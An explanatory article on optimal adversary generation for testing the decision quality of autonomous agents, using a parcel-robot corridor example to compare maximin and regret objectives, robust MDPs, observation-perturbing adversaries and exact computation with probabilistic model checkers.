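# Optimal adversary generation for checking the decision quality of autonomous agents

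## Agents, uncertain environments and the quality of a decision

Optimal adversary generation is a technique for testing autonomous agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and choose their own actions, such as a warehouse robot, a poker program or a language model that books travel. The tester builds an adversary, which selects the conditions the agent meets, and directs it towards conditions in which the agent makes bad decisions. An adversary is optimal if no other permitted adversary scores higher on a stated objective against the same agent, though this definition leaves open which objective to use.

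He, Shi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning from the Test* that current methods for testing agents that learn by deep reinforcement learning (trial and error, with a neural network making the choices) concentrate on crashes and similar failures, and largely ignore the quality of the agent's decisions. A robotic arm can finish its task but use more energy than necessary, and a delivery robot can reach every customer but take congested streets to do so. He and colleagues point out that such inefficiency can also become dangerous, since a robot that keeps choosing congested routes is more likely to have a traffic accident or run out of battery.

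### A robot with two corridors

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a building and has two ways to go. The long corridor always takes 10 minutes. The short one takes 4 minutes if it is clear and 20 if it is blocked, and the robot cannot tell which until it is inside. Neither corridor carries any risk of collision. If p is the probability that the short corridor is blocked on a given trip, its average time is

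4 × (1 − p) + 20 × p = 4 + 16p minutes,

which is less than 10 exactly when p is below 0.375.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose an action from what it has observed. "Take the bus if it is raining, otherwise cycle" is a commuter's policy. Three robots in this building follow different policies. The first always takes the long corridor, and the second always takes the short one. The third receives the value of p before each trip and takes the short corridor if p is below 0.375, otherwise the long one. Their average times are as follows.

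| Blockage probability p | Always long | Always short | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 min | 5.6 min | 5.6 min |
| 0.2 | 10 min | 7.2 min | 7.2 min |
| 0.375 | 10 min | 10 min | 10 min |
| 0.6 | 10 min | 13.6 min | 10 min |
| 0.9 | 10 min | 18.4 min | 10 min |

All three robots satisfy the rule "never collide" on every trip and at every value of p, so they would score the same on a test suite that checked only for collisions. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a stated property in every case the model allows. It would not distinguish the robots either if "never collide" were the only property being proved.

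That rule is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Another example is "the lift never moves with its doors open". Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the idea formally in *Defining Liveness*. They treat one execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every execution outside the set has a point after which no continuation could satisfy the property. Once the robot has hit a wall, nothing it does later can make the run collision-free, and the log shows when the robot broke the rule. They contrast this with liveness properties, such as "the parcel eventually arrives", which no finite part of a run can violate because the parcel could still arrive later.

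Average travel time does not fit this scheme well because it is a property of the whole distribution of possible trips, not of any single trip. A deadline such as "no trip takes longer than 15 minutes" is a valid safety property, but it can pass a slower robot and fail a better one. At p = 0.2, the threshold robot breaks this deadline on one trip in five, while the always-long robot never breaks it but is 2.8 minutes slower on average. If the recipients need their parcels within 15 minutes, the measure of success should include a penalty for lateness, which may change the best choice. Otherwise, the deadline makes the better robot fail. A tester could also use the safety property "never enter the short corridor when p is above 0.375", but only after working out the best choice.

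### States, returns and beliefs

The usual model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a function R(s, a) giving the expected immediate reward. The next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. In backgammon, for example, what can happen next depends on the position on the board, the dice and whose turn it is, but not on how the players got there.

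The return is the total reward that an agent collects in a run. If the parcel robot receives a reward of −1 per minute, a 20-minute trip has a return of −20. For tasks with no natural end, Kaelbling and colleagues multiply each reward by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, which keeps the sum finite. A single trip down a corridor doesn't need this factor because it ends.

With these pieces "optimal" gets a precise meaning. The best achievable expected return from state s, written V\*(s), satisfies

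V\*(s) = max over actions a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V\*(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states. The quantity in brackets, commonly written Q(s, a), is what the agent can expect if it takes action a now and acts optimally ever after. An action is non-optimal if another action in the same state has a higher Q.

All of this assumes that the agent sees the full state, but the parcel robot cannot see whether the short corridor is blocked when it makes its choice. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, models hidden states by adding a set of possible observations and the probability of each one given the last action and the state it led to. Poker is an everyday example, because each player must act without seeing the other hands. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a large office building. Its sensors sometimes mistake a T-junction for an L-junction,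 and it may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh, with some chance that it is on the fifth.

Such an agent bases its decisions on a belief, which is the set of probabilities it should assign to the hidden states given what it has observed. For example, someone who has lost their keys may think they are probably in the coat and possibly in the car, and will revise that belief if the coat pocket is empty. Kaelbling and colleagues give a small example with four squares in a row. The third is a goal, which the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look alike. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each of the ordinary squares. It moves east, an action that works with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west (at either end of the row, a move into the wall leaves it where it was). It does not see the goal. To update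 its belief, it computes the probability of arriving in each square, rules out the goal because it would have seen it, and rescales the rest to add up to one. The new probabilities are 0.10 for the first square, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, the probability for the fourth square rises to 0.736.

Kaelbling and colleagues state that once an agent has computed its belief in this way, no further data about its past actions or observations would tell it more about the present state or help it to collect more reward. It is therefore fair to compare a decision with the best action given the same belief, and the decision is non-optimal if that action was better. For the parcel robot, the belief about the short corridor is p, and the two actions are worth −(4 + 16p) and −10.

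Gathering information can be worth the time it takes, so some good decisions look wasteful. Suppose the robot could spend one minute looking down the short corridor before choosing a route. At p = 0.2, it would take 5 minutes on the four trips in five when the corridor is clear and 11 minutes on the other, an average of 6.2 minutes, against 7.2 for going straight in. A tester who watched only on a clear day would think the robot had wasted a minute. In a POMDP, every action may both change the world and give the agent information about it, and an optimal policy weighs both effects.

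### Bad decisions and bad outcomes

For the robot that cannot look first, the short corridor is the right choice at p = 0.2 because it averages 7.2 minutes. It remains the right choice even when the corridor is blocked and the trip takes 20 minutes. On those trips, about one in five, the always-long robot arrives 10 minutes earlier despite having the worse policy. A tester who ranked the two robots on a single blocked trip would get the order wrong.

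Regret is the standard measure for such comparisons. It is the return of a stated comparator minus the return of the agent under test (the fixed decision-maker whose choices the tester is checking) in the same environment. If a shopper waits nine minutes in one queue when the next would have taken four, the shopper's regret against the best queue is five minutes. But the shopper could not have known which queue would be faster, so a regret value means little unless we also know what information the comparator had.

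In the corridor example, a robot's regret depends on what the comparator knows. At p = 0.2, a comparator that knows in advance whether the short corridor is blocked averages 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 minutes. Against it, the threshold robot's regret is 10 minutes on a blocked day and zero on a clear one, an average of 2 minutes. No robot that knows only p can avoid those 2 minutes, so they are not a fault of the policy. If the comparator also knows only p, the threshold robot's average regret falls to zero, while the always-long robot's is 2.8 minutes, all of it avoidable.

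The same caution applies outside toy examples. *OOM-RL II* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faults in software that AI agents build and keep modifying, uses the term "outcome-diagnosis gap" for the gap between what an external result establishes and the strongest explanation of its cause that the evidence supports. A financial loss does not by itself show a defect in the software or in the model behind it. Even underperformance against a benchmark depends on which benchmark is chosen and on the timing and length of the period.

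An agent can fail because of its environment. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors* (2025) gives the example of a warehouse robot that repeatedly fails to carry packages from the counter to a storage area. Its policy may be flawed, but some layouts are hard for any robot, such as a warehouse with badly placed air vents, and some tasks are impossible for every agent. If both corridors in the parcel robot's building were closed for repairs, all three robots would fail to deliver, but each would have zero regret because no comparator could have done better. An adversary that only tries to make the agent's results as bad as possible can end up finding situations like this, from which we learn nothing about the agent.

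### The oracle problem

Every test needs a test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an observed behaviour passes or fails. The answers at the back of a mathematics textbook are an oracle for the exercises. William Howden's 1981 description of oracles, quoted on the software-testing blog DevelopSense, includes tables, hand-calculated values, simulated results and informal statements of requirements. The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes it as a bottleneck in test automation. Without an automatic oracle, a person has to judge the results.

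The problem is mild for crashes. *Gimitest*, a tool for testing policies (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), is applied to an agent that lands a spaceship. The test starts the ship at high altitude with little fuel, and the oracle checks whether it lands without crashing or running out of fuel. That check requires no knowledge of how to fly the ship, but judging that a successful landing used too much fuel requires some idea of how little would have been enough.

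He and colleagues make this point about learning agents in general, noting that in complex environments the best possible return is either unknown or too hard to compute, so there is no correct answer to compare the agent's result with. A small, fully specified model does have a correct answer. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes a method that uses a model checker, a program that works systematically through a mathematical model, to compute exact values for every state and rank the available actions. That ranking serves as the oracle. The parcel robot example is even simpler, and one line of arithmetic gives the threshold.

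When nobody can compute the optimum, a tester can still look for something better than what the agent did. He and colleagues run a second agent from the same starting state, and count an optimality fault whenever it collects more reward than the agent under test. A higher reward proves that the agent under test fell short, provided that luck did not decide the comparison. He and colleagues rule out luck by assuming a deterministic environment. If the second agent does no better, the agent under test may be near-optimal, as they conclude, but the second agent may also be weak. For example, in the corridors at p = 0.2, the always-long robot would look faultless to a tester whose only other robot also chose the long corridor.

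More than one action can also be optimal. At p = 0.375 both corridors take 10 minutes on average, so an oracle that accepted only one of them would wrongly fail a robot that chose the other. Comparing the values of actions is safer than comparing the actions themselves. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes the oracle problem as especially acute for agents built on language models, because the same request can produce different but equally acceptable responses across runs, and what is acceptable may depend on whether the user is a product manager or a technical lead.

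### What an adversary can control

An adversary may set up the environment before the run begins, for example by choosing the spaceship's altitude and fuel or the parcel robot's value of p. It may control events or opponents during the run, such as the other player in poker. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes applying disturbances to a simulated system to find failures. An adversary may instead falsify what the agent observes. Gross and colleagues give the example of a false altitude reading that makes the spaceship fire its thrusters too late.

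A false reading can lead an agent to a worse outcome even when it decides well. If the threshold robot receives a reading of 0.6 for p when the true value is 0.2, it will take the long corridor and lose 2.8 minutes on average. That is the right choice given the reading and no reason to doubt it. The test usefully shows that the robot depends on its source of information, but it doesn't reveal a flaw in the robot's decision rule.

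## Theory: what an optimal adversary should maximise

An adversary with any of these powers needs an objective, a score that ranks the environments it could choose. It can search for the environment where the agent's return is lowest or the one where its regret is highest, and the tester can restrict either search to reasonably probable environments. Both objectives come from decision theory, which uses them to choose a policy under uncertainty. A tester already has a policy, so they need only the part of each formula that finds the worst environment for that policy.

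### The lowest return

Write V_u^π for the expected return of policy π in environment u, and U for the set of environments the adversary may choose from. An adversary that seeks the lowest return computes

min over u in U of V_u^π.

A designer who wants the best worst case then maximises this quantity over π, which is why the rule is called maximin. A hiker who packs for the coldest possible night is following it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) credits the rule to the statistician Abraham Wald.

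In a robust MDP, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie within some set. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) describes the maximin problem for such models as a contest in which the decision-maker chooses a policy, then an adversary observes it and picks the probabilities that minimise the decision-maker's reward. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, set up the same game with costs instead of rewards and nature as the opponent. They were concerned about estimation error, because designers usually estimate transition probabilities from data and a small error can change the best policy a great deal.

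For the parcel robot, u is the blockage probability p, which the adversary can set anywhere from 0 to 1. The always-long robot takes 10 minutes whatever p is. The threshold robot averages 4 + 16p minutes below p = 0.375 and 10 minutes above it, so its worst average is also 10. The adversary therefore gives both robots the same score, even though the threshold robot makes the best choice at every p and the always-long robot ignores p. The adversary does catch the always-short robot, which takes 20 minutes at p = 1.

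An agent's return depends on how well it decides and on how hard the environment is. *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Engelen, Junges and colleagues, 2026) points out that a low worst-case return does not show whether the policy is poor or the environment is hard for every policy. Dennis and colleagues describe the same problem in mazes, where an adversary that minimises the agent's reward has an incentive to put the goal out of reach.

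### The highest regret

Regret removes the difficulty of the environment by subtraction. The adversary computes

max over u in U of (V\*_u − V_u^π),

where V\*_u is the best expected return that any policy can achieve in u. This is why every robot had zero regret when both corridors were closed. Dennis and colleagues credit the matching rule for designers, minimax regret, to Leonard Savage. It selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

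In the corridors, the comparator takes whichever route has the shorter average time at the given p. The always-long robot loses 10 − (4 + 16p) = 6 − 16p minutes when p is below 0.375 and nothing otherwise. The adversary therefore sets p = 0 and exposes a loss of 6 minutes. The threshold robot matches the comparator at every p, so the same adversary finds no loss.

Now suppose the robot isn't told p, but the comparator still knows it. If the robot takes the short corridor with probability x, its average time is 10(1 − x) + (4 + 16p)x.

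- Below p = 0.375 the comparator takes the short corridor. The robot's regret is (1 − x)(6 − 16p), which is largest at p = 0, where it equals 6(1 − x).
- Above p = 0.375 the comparator takes the long corridor. The robot's regret is x(16p − 6), which is largest at p = 1, where it equals 10x.

Raising x reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. Setting 6(1 − x) = 10x gives x = 0.375 and a regret of 3.75 minutes. Engelen and colleagues use the general form in one of their proofs. If the two losses are (1 − x)D and xE, the lowest achievable regret is DE/(D + E), which here is 60/16 = 3.75 minutes.

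| Robot | Longest average time | Where | Largest regret | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 10 min | any p | 6 min | p = 0 |
| Always short | 20 min | p = 1 | 10 min | p = 1 |
| Threshold (knows p) | 10 min | p ≥ 0.375 | 0 min | any p |
| Short with probability 0.375 | 13.75 min | p = 1 | 3.75 min | p = 0 or 1 |

The two rules select different robots from those that do not know p. Maximin selects the always-long robot, because any chance of entering the short corridor makes the worst average longer than 10 minutes. Minimax regret selects a robot with a worst average of 13.75 minutes, because it loses less when the short corridor is clear.

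The mixture works only if the adversary must fix p before the robot makes its random choice. An adversary that saw the choice first would block the short corridor whenever the robot chose it and clear it otherwise. The mixed robot's average regret would then be 0.375 × 10 + 0.625 × 6 = 7.5 minutes, worse than the always-long robot's 6. The definition of the adversary must therefore specify the order of moves.

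### A limit on improbable environments

An adversary that sets p = 0 or p = 1 may be describing a building that does not exist. Suppose the robot's log covers 100 trips and the short corridor was blocked on 20 of them. Iyengar shows how to turn such data into a limit. Let p̂ be the observed frequency, here 0.2, and allow only those values of p for which

p ln(p/p̂) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p̂)) ≤ t.

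The left side is the relative entropy between p and p̂, which is zero when they are equal and grows as they move apart. For two possible outcomes, a large number of observations n and a confidence level of 95%, a standard statistical result gives t = 3.84/(2n). With n = 100, the adversary may choose any p between about 0.126 and 0.282. Nilim and El Ghaoui build a similar set from the likelihood of the data, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* also takes the worst case over a region that contains the unknown parameters with a chosen probability.

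Under this limit, the regret-seeking adversary picks p = 0.126 against the always-long robot and finds a loss of 4 minutes instead of 6. The always-short robot's regret falls from 10 minutes to zero, since the short corridor is the better choice at every permitted p. Even the lowest-return adversary can now distinguish the always-long robot, at 10 minutes, from the threshold robot, at 8.5, which it could not do before. That result depends on the data, because both robots would score 10 again if the permitted range extended past 0.375.

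The limit also hides a fault in the always-short robot, which still ignores p and would do badly in a building with more blockages. A tester should keep the limit to find out how the robot will perform in this building, but widen it to find out whether the robot uses the information it receives.

This limit applies to p, an unknown but fixed feature of the building. A blockage on a particular trip is a chance event with probability p. An adversary that picks such events directly needs a limit on the probability of the events themselves. Searches in simulation often pick events directly and weight each sequence of events by its likelihood.

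### The adversary's own decision problem

Finding the lowest return can require planning, because the adversary may act several times in one run. Suppose a robot's route has two junctions, and the robot always takes the short corridor at each. Both corridors take 4 minutes when clear, but the first takes 20 when blocked and the second takes 30. The adversary can block only one, and it decides whether to block each corridor as the robot reaches it.

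The adversary can work backwards from the second junction. If it still has its blockage there, it should use it, because that stretch then takes 30 minutes instead of 4. At the first junction, blocking gives a total of 20 + 4 = 24 minutes and waiting gives 4 + 30 = 34, so it should wait. An adversary that always caused the largest immediate delay would block at the first junction, for a total of only 24 minutes.

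This is an MDP with the adversary as the decision-maker. The state is the robot's position together with the number of blockages left, and the actions are to block or not to block. The reward is the delay, or in general the negative of the agent's reward. The robot's policy is fixed, so the tester can treat the robot as one more part of the environment, and the next state depends only on the present state and what the adversary does. For a deterministic policy π, the agent's worst-case return satisfies

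V^π(s) = min over permitted p of [ R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ p(s′) V^π(s′) ].

Iyengar gives a version of this equation, as do Nilim and El Ghaoui. It resembles the equation for an optimal policy, but with a minimum over transition probabilities in place of the agent's choice of action. A model checker can solve it exactly for small models.

The equation requires that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choices in other states, an assumption that Iyengar calls rectangularity. The rule of one blockage per trip breaks this assumption if the state includes only the robot's position. Adding the number of remaining blockages to the state restores it.

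Iyengar also compares an adversary that may change the probabilities at every visit to a state with one that must fix them in advance. Against a policy that depends only on the current state, both drive the return equally low, because the agent reacts the same way at every visit. If the robot learns from its trips, however, an adversary free to change p could do more harm by leaving the short corridor clear until the robot came to rely on it, and then blocking it.

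If the adversary can observe the agent's memory, the tester adds that memory to the state and the problem is still an MDP; otherwise it is a POMDP. Suppose the robot remembers whether it got stuck at the second junction yesterday, and if so takes a 10-minute detour there. The adversary cannot observe this memory and assigns each case a probability of one half. Blocking the first corridor now gives 20 + (4 + 10)/2 = 27 minutes on average, while waiting gives 4 + (30 + 10)/2 = 24, so the adversary should block the first corridor now.

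An adversary that could read the memory would wait if the robot had not got stuck (34 minutes) and block the first corridor if it had (30 minutes), for an average of 32 minutes. Each adversary is optimal given what it can observe, so a tester should state what the adversary observes as well as what it controls. If the robot's behaviour at the first junction were evidence about its memory, an adversary that could not read the memory could still update its belief about it, just as the office robot updates its belief about its location.

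Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) analyse both the adversary's problem and the agent's in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, where the adversary falsifies observations. The adversary faces an MDP if the agent is fixed and its policy depends only on the current observation, a result they take from their earlier paper. When the adversary is fixed instead, the agent faces a POMDP and may need to remember the history of the run.

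### Why regret is harder to compute

Written out in full, the regret objective is

max over u in U of [ (max over policies π′ of V_u^π′) − V_u^π ].

Each candidate environment has its own best policy, so the adversary's optimisation contains a second one to find that policy. The adversary also cannot simply make every state worse, because a change that hurts the agent may hurt the comparator just as much. The problem is easy against the always-long robot, which never enters the short corridor. The adversary only has to make that corridor as good as possible for the comparator.

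In general, the agent and comparator meet the same uncertain events, which can make the computation much harder. Engelen and colleagues cite earlier results that, under rectangularity, a fixed policy's worst-case return can be found in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model. They prove that, even under rectangularity, certifying that the policy's regret stays below a given number is coNP-hard. This means it is at least as hard as proving that no assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, and nobody knows a method that does this quickly for all formulas. Their proof encodes a formula in the environment so that nature can create the largest gap between two policies only by finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

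The worst environment may lie between the extremes. In an example from the same paper, a step fails with probability x, after which one policy returns to the start and tries again while the other gives up. With a discount factor of one half, the advantage of trying again is x(1 − x)/(4 − x). This is zero at x = 0, where the step never fails, and at x = 1, where it always does. The advantage peaks at about 0.072 near x = 0.54, so an adversary that tried only the two extremes would miss it. The parcel robot's regret, however, peaks at an endpoint, because the robot faces the uncertain corridor only once per trip and its average time is linear in p.

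A tester can avoid much of the difficulty by listing a finite set of environments, finding the best policy for each, and comparing that policy's return with the agent's. Engelen and colleagues estimate regret this way from 1,000 random parameter settings, and they note that the largest regret in a sample can only understate the true maximum.

The designer's problem is still hard when the list of MDPs is finite. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) proves that finding a minimax-regret policy is NP-hard even when the designer wants a single policy. The proof builds one MDP for each clause of a logical formula, and the policy's action in each state sets one variable to true or false. A single policy can have zero regret in every MDP only if the formula is satisfiable. A tester who already has a policy does not need to solve this problem.

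### Which comparator condemns a sound gamble

Suppose the comparator is now given whether the short corridor is blocked on each trip, as well as p. Its average time is then 4(1 − p) + 10p = 4 + 6p, and even the threshold robot has regret, equal to 10p below p = 0.375 and 6(1 − p) above. An adversary that maximises this regret sets p = 0.375 and reports 3.75 minutes. But at that p both corridors take the same time on average, so the robot cannot choose wrongly, and the adversary has only found the building where seeing the blockage would save the most time.

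*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes the same effect in a pair of T-shaped mazes. The goal is in the left arm of one maze and the right arm of the other, and the agent cannot tell the mazes apart. Reaching the goal earns 1 and failing earns −1, so an agent that guesses averages 0. A comparator that knows which maze it is in earns 1, so the agent has a regret of 1 that it cannot reduce. An adversary that maximises regret will keep choosing these mazes over ordinary ones in which the regret is at most 0.9, even if the agent could still improve in the ordinary ones.

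A comparator with only the agent's information avoids this error, since the threshold robot has no regret against it at any p. But if the robot does not know p, the tester has to decide how probable each value is. If all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the short corridor averages 12 minutes and the always-long robot has no regret. The mixed robot, which minimises maximum regret, loses 0.375 × 2 = 0.75 minutes on average. If the tester instead thinks p is 0.2 on average, always-short is the best choice and the mixed robot loses 1.75 minutes. Minimax regret does not require these probabilities, but its 3.75 minutes measure what the robot loses by not knowing p and are not evidence of a bad decision.

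The agent and comparator also differ in computing power. A robot can deliver 12 parcels in 479,001,600 different orders. If it has one second to choose and the comparator has a day, the comparator may well find a shorter route from the same map. The robot's decision was then non-optimal, since a better one was available on the same information, but perhaps no program could have found it in a second. A comparator with the same time limit would show whether a better program could have found a shorter route in that time.

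Limited comparators can also miss faults because their returns are at most V\*_u, so any error they introduce understates the regret. The table gives average regret at p = 0.2 against three comparators.

| Comparator | Threshold robot | Always-long robot |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the blockage | 2 min | 4.8 min |
| Knows only p | 0 min | 2.8 min |
| Another always-long robot | −2.8 min | 0 min |

Only the comparator that sees the blockage condemns the threshold robot's gamble.

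Some ways of estimating regret reintroduce hidden luck. PAIRED, the training method of Dennis and colleagues, uses a second learning agent as the comparator and subtracts the first agent's average return from the return of the second agent's best run. They found that this reduced noise. In the corridors at p = 0.2, however, two identical threshold robots would appear to differ by 3.2 minutes under this estimate, because the average trip takes 7.2 minutes and the best of several almost certainly takes 4. Comparing averages would remove this false regret.

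### Adversaries that falsify observations

When the adversary changes what the agent sees, the comparison of information becomes harder still. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this case as a state-adversarial MDP. In state s, the adversary shows the agent a false state ŝ from a permitted set B(s), usually states close to the true one. The agent acts as if it were in ŝ, but the environment moves on from s. The worst-case return satisfies

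V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a|ŝ) Σ p(s′|s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ],

where the first sum runs over actions and the second over next states. They prove that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to the return under the optimal adversary. This is again an MDP for the adversary, whose action is the choice of false state.

The 2021 paper uses this result to train an adversary by reinforcement learning. The adversary receives the negative of the agent's reward and needs no access to the agent's internal workings, since it can learn by watching what the agent does. One of the test agents controls Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and the adversary may shift each number in the agent's observations by up to 0.15. Over 50 runs, the agent's average reward was 5,687 without interference and 5,261 with random noise. The strongest earlier attack reduced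 it to 268, and the learned adversary reduced it to −872. Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks because the adversary's neural network only approximates the solution of the MDP. A stronger adversary might therefore reduce the reward further.

As with the parcel robot's false reading, such a result does not show that the agent chose badly given what it saw. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a small grid containing a goal and several traps. The agent follows an optimal policy computed without a neural network, so approximation error plays no part. An adversary allowed to shift the agent's observed position by one square can repeatedly make it walk into a trap, even though the agent makes the right move for the square it observed.

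Zhang and colleagues then gave a POMDP solver a model of the grid that included the adversary. The resulting policy uses eight memory states and earns close to the full reward despite the false observations. However, the solver knew how the adversary would distort each position, which the original agent did not. Using this policy as the comparator would therefore repeat the error of using the comparator that sees the blockage.

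An adversary can also reverse the ranking of policies. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which the policy that is optimal without an adversary gets no reward under false observations, while a random policy still gets some. They also prove that in some of these problems no policy based only on the current observation is best from every starting state, so the tester may have no single optimal policy of that kind to compare the agent with.

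If the adversary can shift the parcel robot's reading of p by up to 0.1, it can add at most 16 × 0.1 = 1.6 minutes to the robot's average time, because a small error changes the robot's choice only when the two corridors take nearly the same time on average. The worst case is a true p of 0.475 that the robot reads as just under the threshold of 0.375. The robot then takes the short corridor and averages 11.6 minutes instead of 10.

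The robot would be at fault if it had reason to distrust the reading. For example, if the display showed 0.6 but the corridor had been blocked on only 20 of the last 100 trips, a robot with access to the trip log should take it into account. The tester can then compare the robot with a policy that has the same display, log and knowledge of how often the display is wrong.

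## Exact computation: optimal adversaries from a model checker

If a tester can write the environment down as an MDP of moderate size, a probabilistic model checker can compute the optimal adversary exactly. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck et al., 2026) describes the process. The user supplies a probabilistic model and a question, such as how long a task takes on average. The model checker builds every state and transition, solves a set of equations over them and returns the answer. It can also output the strategy that produces that answer.

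Volk and colleagues demonstrate the open-source model checker Storm on a children's board game, First Orchard. The players roll a die with four fruit faces, a basket and a raven. They pick one fruit of the kind shown if they roll a fruit, pick any fruit if they roll the basket, and move a raven one step towards the orchard if they roll the raven. They win if they pick all the fruit before the raven arrives. The rolls are random, but the players choose which fruit to take after a basket. Storm can compute the highest and lowest probabilities of winning over all ways of making that choice. The full game has about 22,500 states.

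The manual of PRISM, another model checker, uses "adversary" for any rule that settles all the open choices in a model, hostile or not. In First Orchard, the adversary is a player trying to win. Once an adversary is fixed, only chance remains, and each question about the model has a single answer. PRISM can, for example, compute the highest probability of reaching a state labelled "error" and then export an adversary that attains it, as a list of transitions with one choice kept in each state. To obtain a hostile adversary, a tester fixes the agent's policy and leaves open only the choices the environment controls.

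### Value iteration

Most model checkers solve their equations by value iteration. The program starts with a guess for the value of every state, usually zero. It puts these guesses into the right-hand side of the equations, gets better ones, and repeats.

Suppose the parcel robot is stuck behind a trolley that moves away with probability one half each minute. The robot's expected delay V satisfies V = 1 + 0.5V, so V is 2 minutes. Starting from zero, value iteration gives 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, converging to 2. When the model contains open choices, each step also takes the maximum or minimum over them.

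The program has to stop at some point, and a small change between steps does not guarantee a small error. If the trolley moves away with probability 1 in 1,000, the true delay is 1,000 minutes. A program that stops when its guess changes by less than 0.01 would report about 990. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) mentions variants of value iteration that guarantee the accuracy of the result. It also lists two alternatives, linear programming and policy iteration, but explains that tools tend to use value iteration because it scales better to large models.

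### Two trips and one blockage

Now suppose the robot makes two trips, and the environment may block the short corridor on at most one of them, choosing whether to do so after the robot has entered. As before, the long corridor takes 10 minutes, and the short one takes 4 when clear and 20 when blocked. The state consists of the number of trips left and whether the environment has used its blockage.

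Against the always-short robot, we work backwards from the last trip. That trip takes 20 minutes if the environment has not yet used its blockage and 4 if it has. Blocking on the first trip therefore gives a total of 20 + 4 = 24 minutes, and waiting gives 4 + 20 = 24. The worst case is 24 minutes, and both adversaries are optimal.

To find out whether another robot could do better, we give the robot a choice as well. In each state it picks the corridor with the lower worst-case total, assuming it chooses well afterwards.

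| Trips left | Blockage | Long corridor | Short corridor | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used | 10 min | 4 min | Short |
| 1 | Available | 10 min | 20 min | Long |
| 2 | Available | 10 + 10 = 20 min | 24 min | Long |

The best robot guarantees 20 minutes, so the always-short robot's guarantee is 4 minutes worse. This calculation is value iteration with two passes, one for each trip, and it is exact because the task ends after two trips.

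The table also shows a mistake that a single run against an optimal adversary can miss. If the environment blocks the first trip, the always-short robot makes only one bad choice, because the short corridor is then the right one for the second trip. If the environment waits, the robot chooses badly twice, and the second choice loses 10 minutes. The total is the same in both cases only because the clear first trip had put the robot 6 minutes ahead of the guarantee. If a model checker exports only the adversary that blocks first, the run will not reveal the second mistake.

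The 4-minute shortfall is a difference between worst cases. If a blockage occurred by chance on half of all pairs of trips, the always-short robot would average 16 minutes, compared with 20 for the always-long robot. A tester who knows this probability should model the blockage as a chance event instead of letting the adversary choose when it occurs.

The result also depends on whose choices are left open. If one adversary controls both the robot and the corridor, the total time can be as low as 8 minutes or as high as 30. The 30-minute case occurs when the robot is blocked in the short corridor and then takes the long one. These figures are bounds for every robot in this building, so they don't show how well any particular robot decides.

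### Two-player models

The guarantee of 20 minutes comes from a calculation in which the robot minimises the time and the environment maximises it. An ordinary MDP has one decision-maker, so the model checker needs a stochastic game, which is an MDP with several players. PRISM-games, an extension of PRISM, handles these games. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), it supports turn-based games and concurrent ones, in which players move at the same time, and users can export or simulate the strategies it finds.

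In the calculation above, the environment sees which corridor the robot has entered before deciding whether to block. Suppose instead that both choose simultaneously and learn each other's choice after the trip. A blockage is then wasted if the robot takes the long corridor. The robot's optimal strategy is to take the short corridor on the first trip with probability 0.375. If the environment blocks that trip, the average total is 0.375 × 24 + 0.625 × 14 = 17.75 minutes. If the environment waits, the average is the same, 0.375 × 14 + 0.625 × 20 = 17.75 minutes.

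The always-long robot, which was optimal in the turn-based game, is now 2.25 minutes worse than the best robot, which randomises. The randomising robot averages 17.75 minutes but sometimes takes 24, so the always-long robot is still the right choice if the recipients need a firm limit of 20 minutes.

### The model checker as a test oracle

The same computation ranks the actions in every state by value, so it also provides an exact oracle for individual decisions. The size of a mistake is the difference in value between the best action and the chosen one.

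A tester can also compare a policy's overall result with the best possible one. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) did this for a model of intensive care with 717 states. Its 25 possible treatments combine doses of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. Storm computed a survival probability of 0.633 under the worst policy and 0.8751 under the best. About 12.5% of the modelled patients therefore die even under the best policy, and a tester should not count those deaths against the policy being tested.

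Gross also trained a neural-network policy that reached 0.8751. The match is less impressive because he first trained the network to copy the optimal policy, and during further training a filter replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one.

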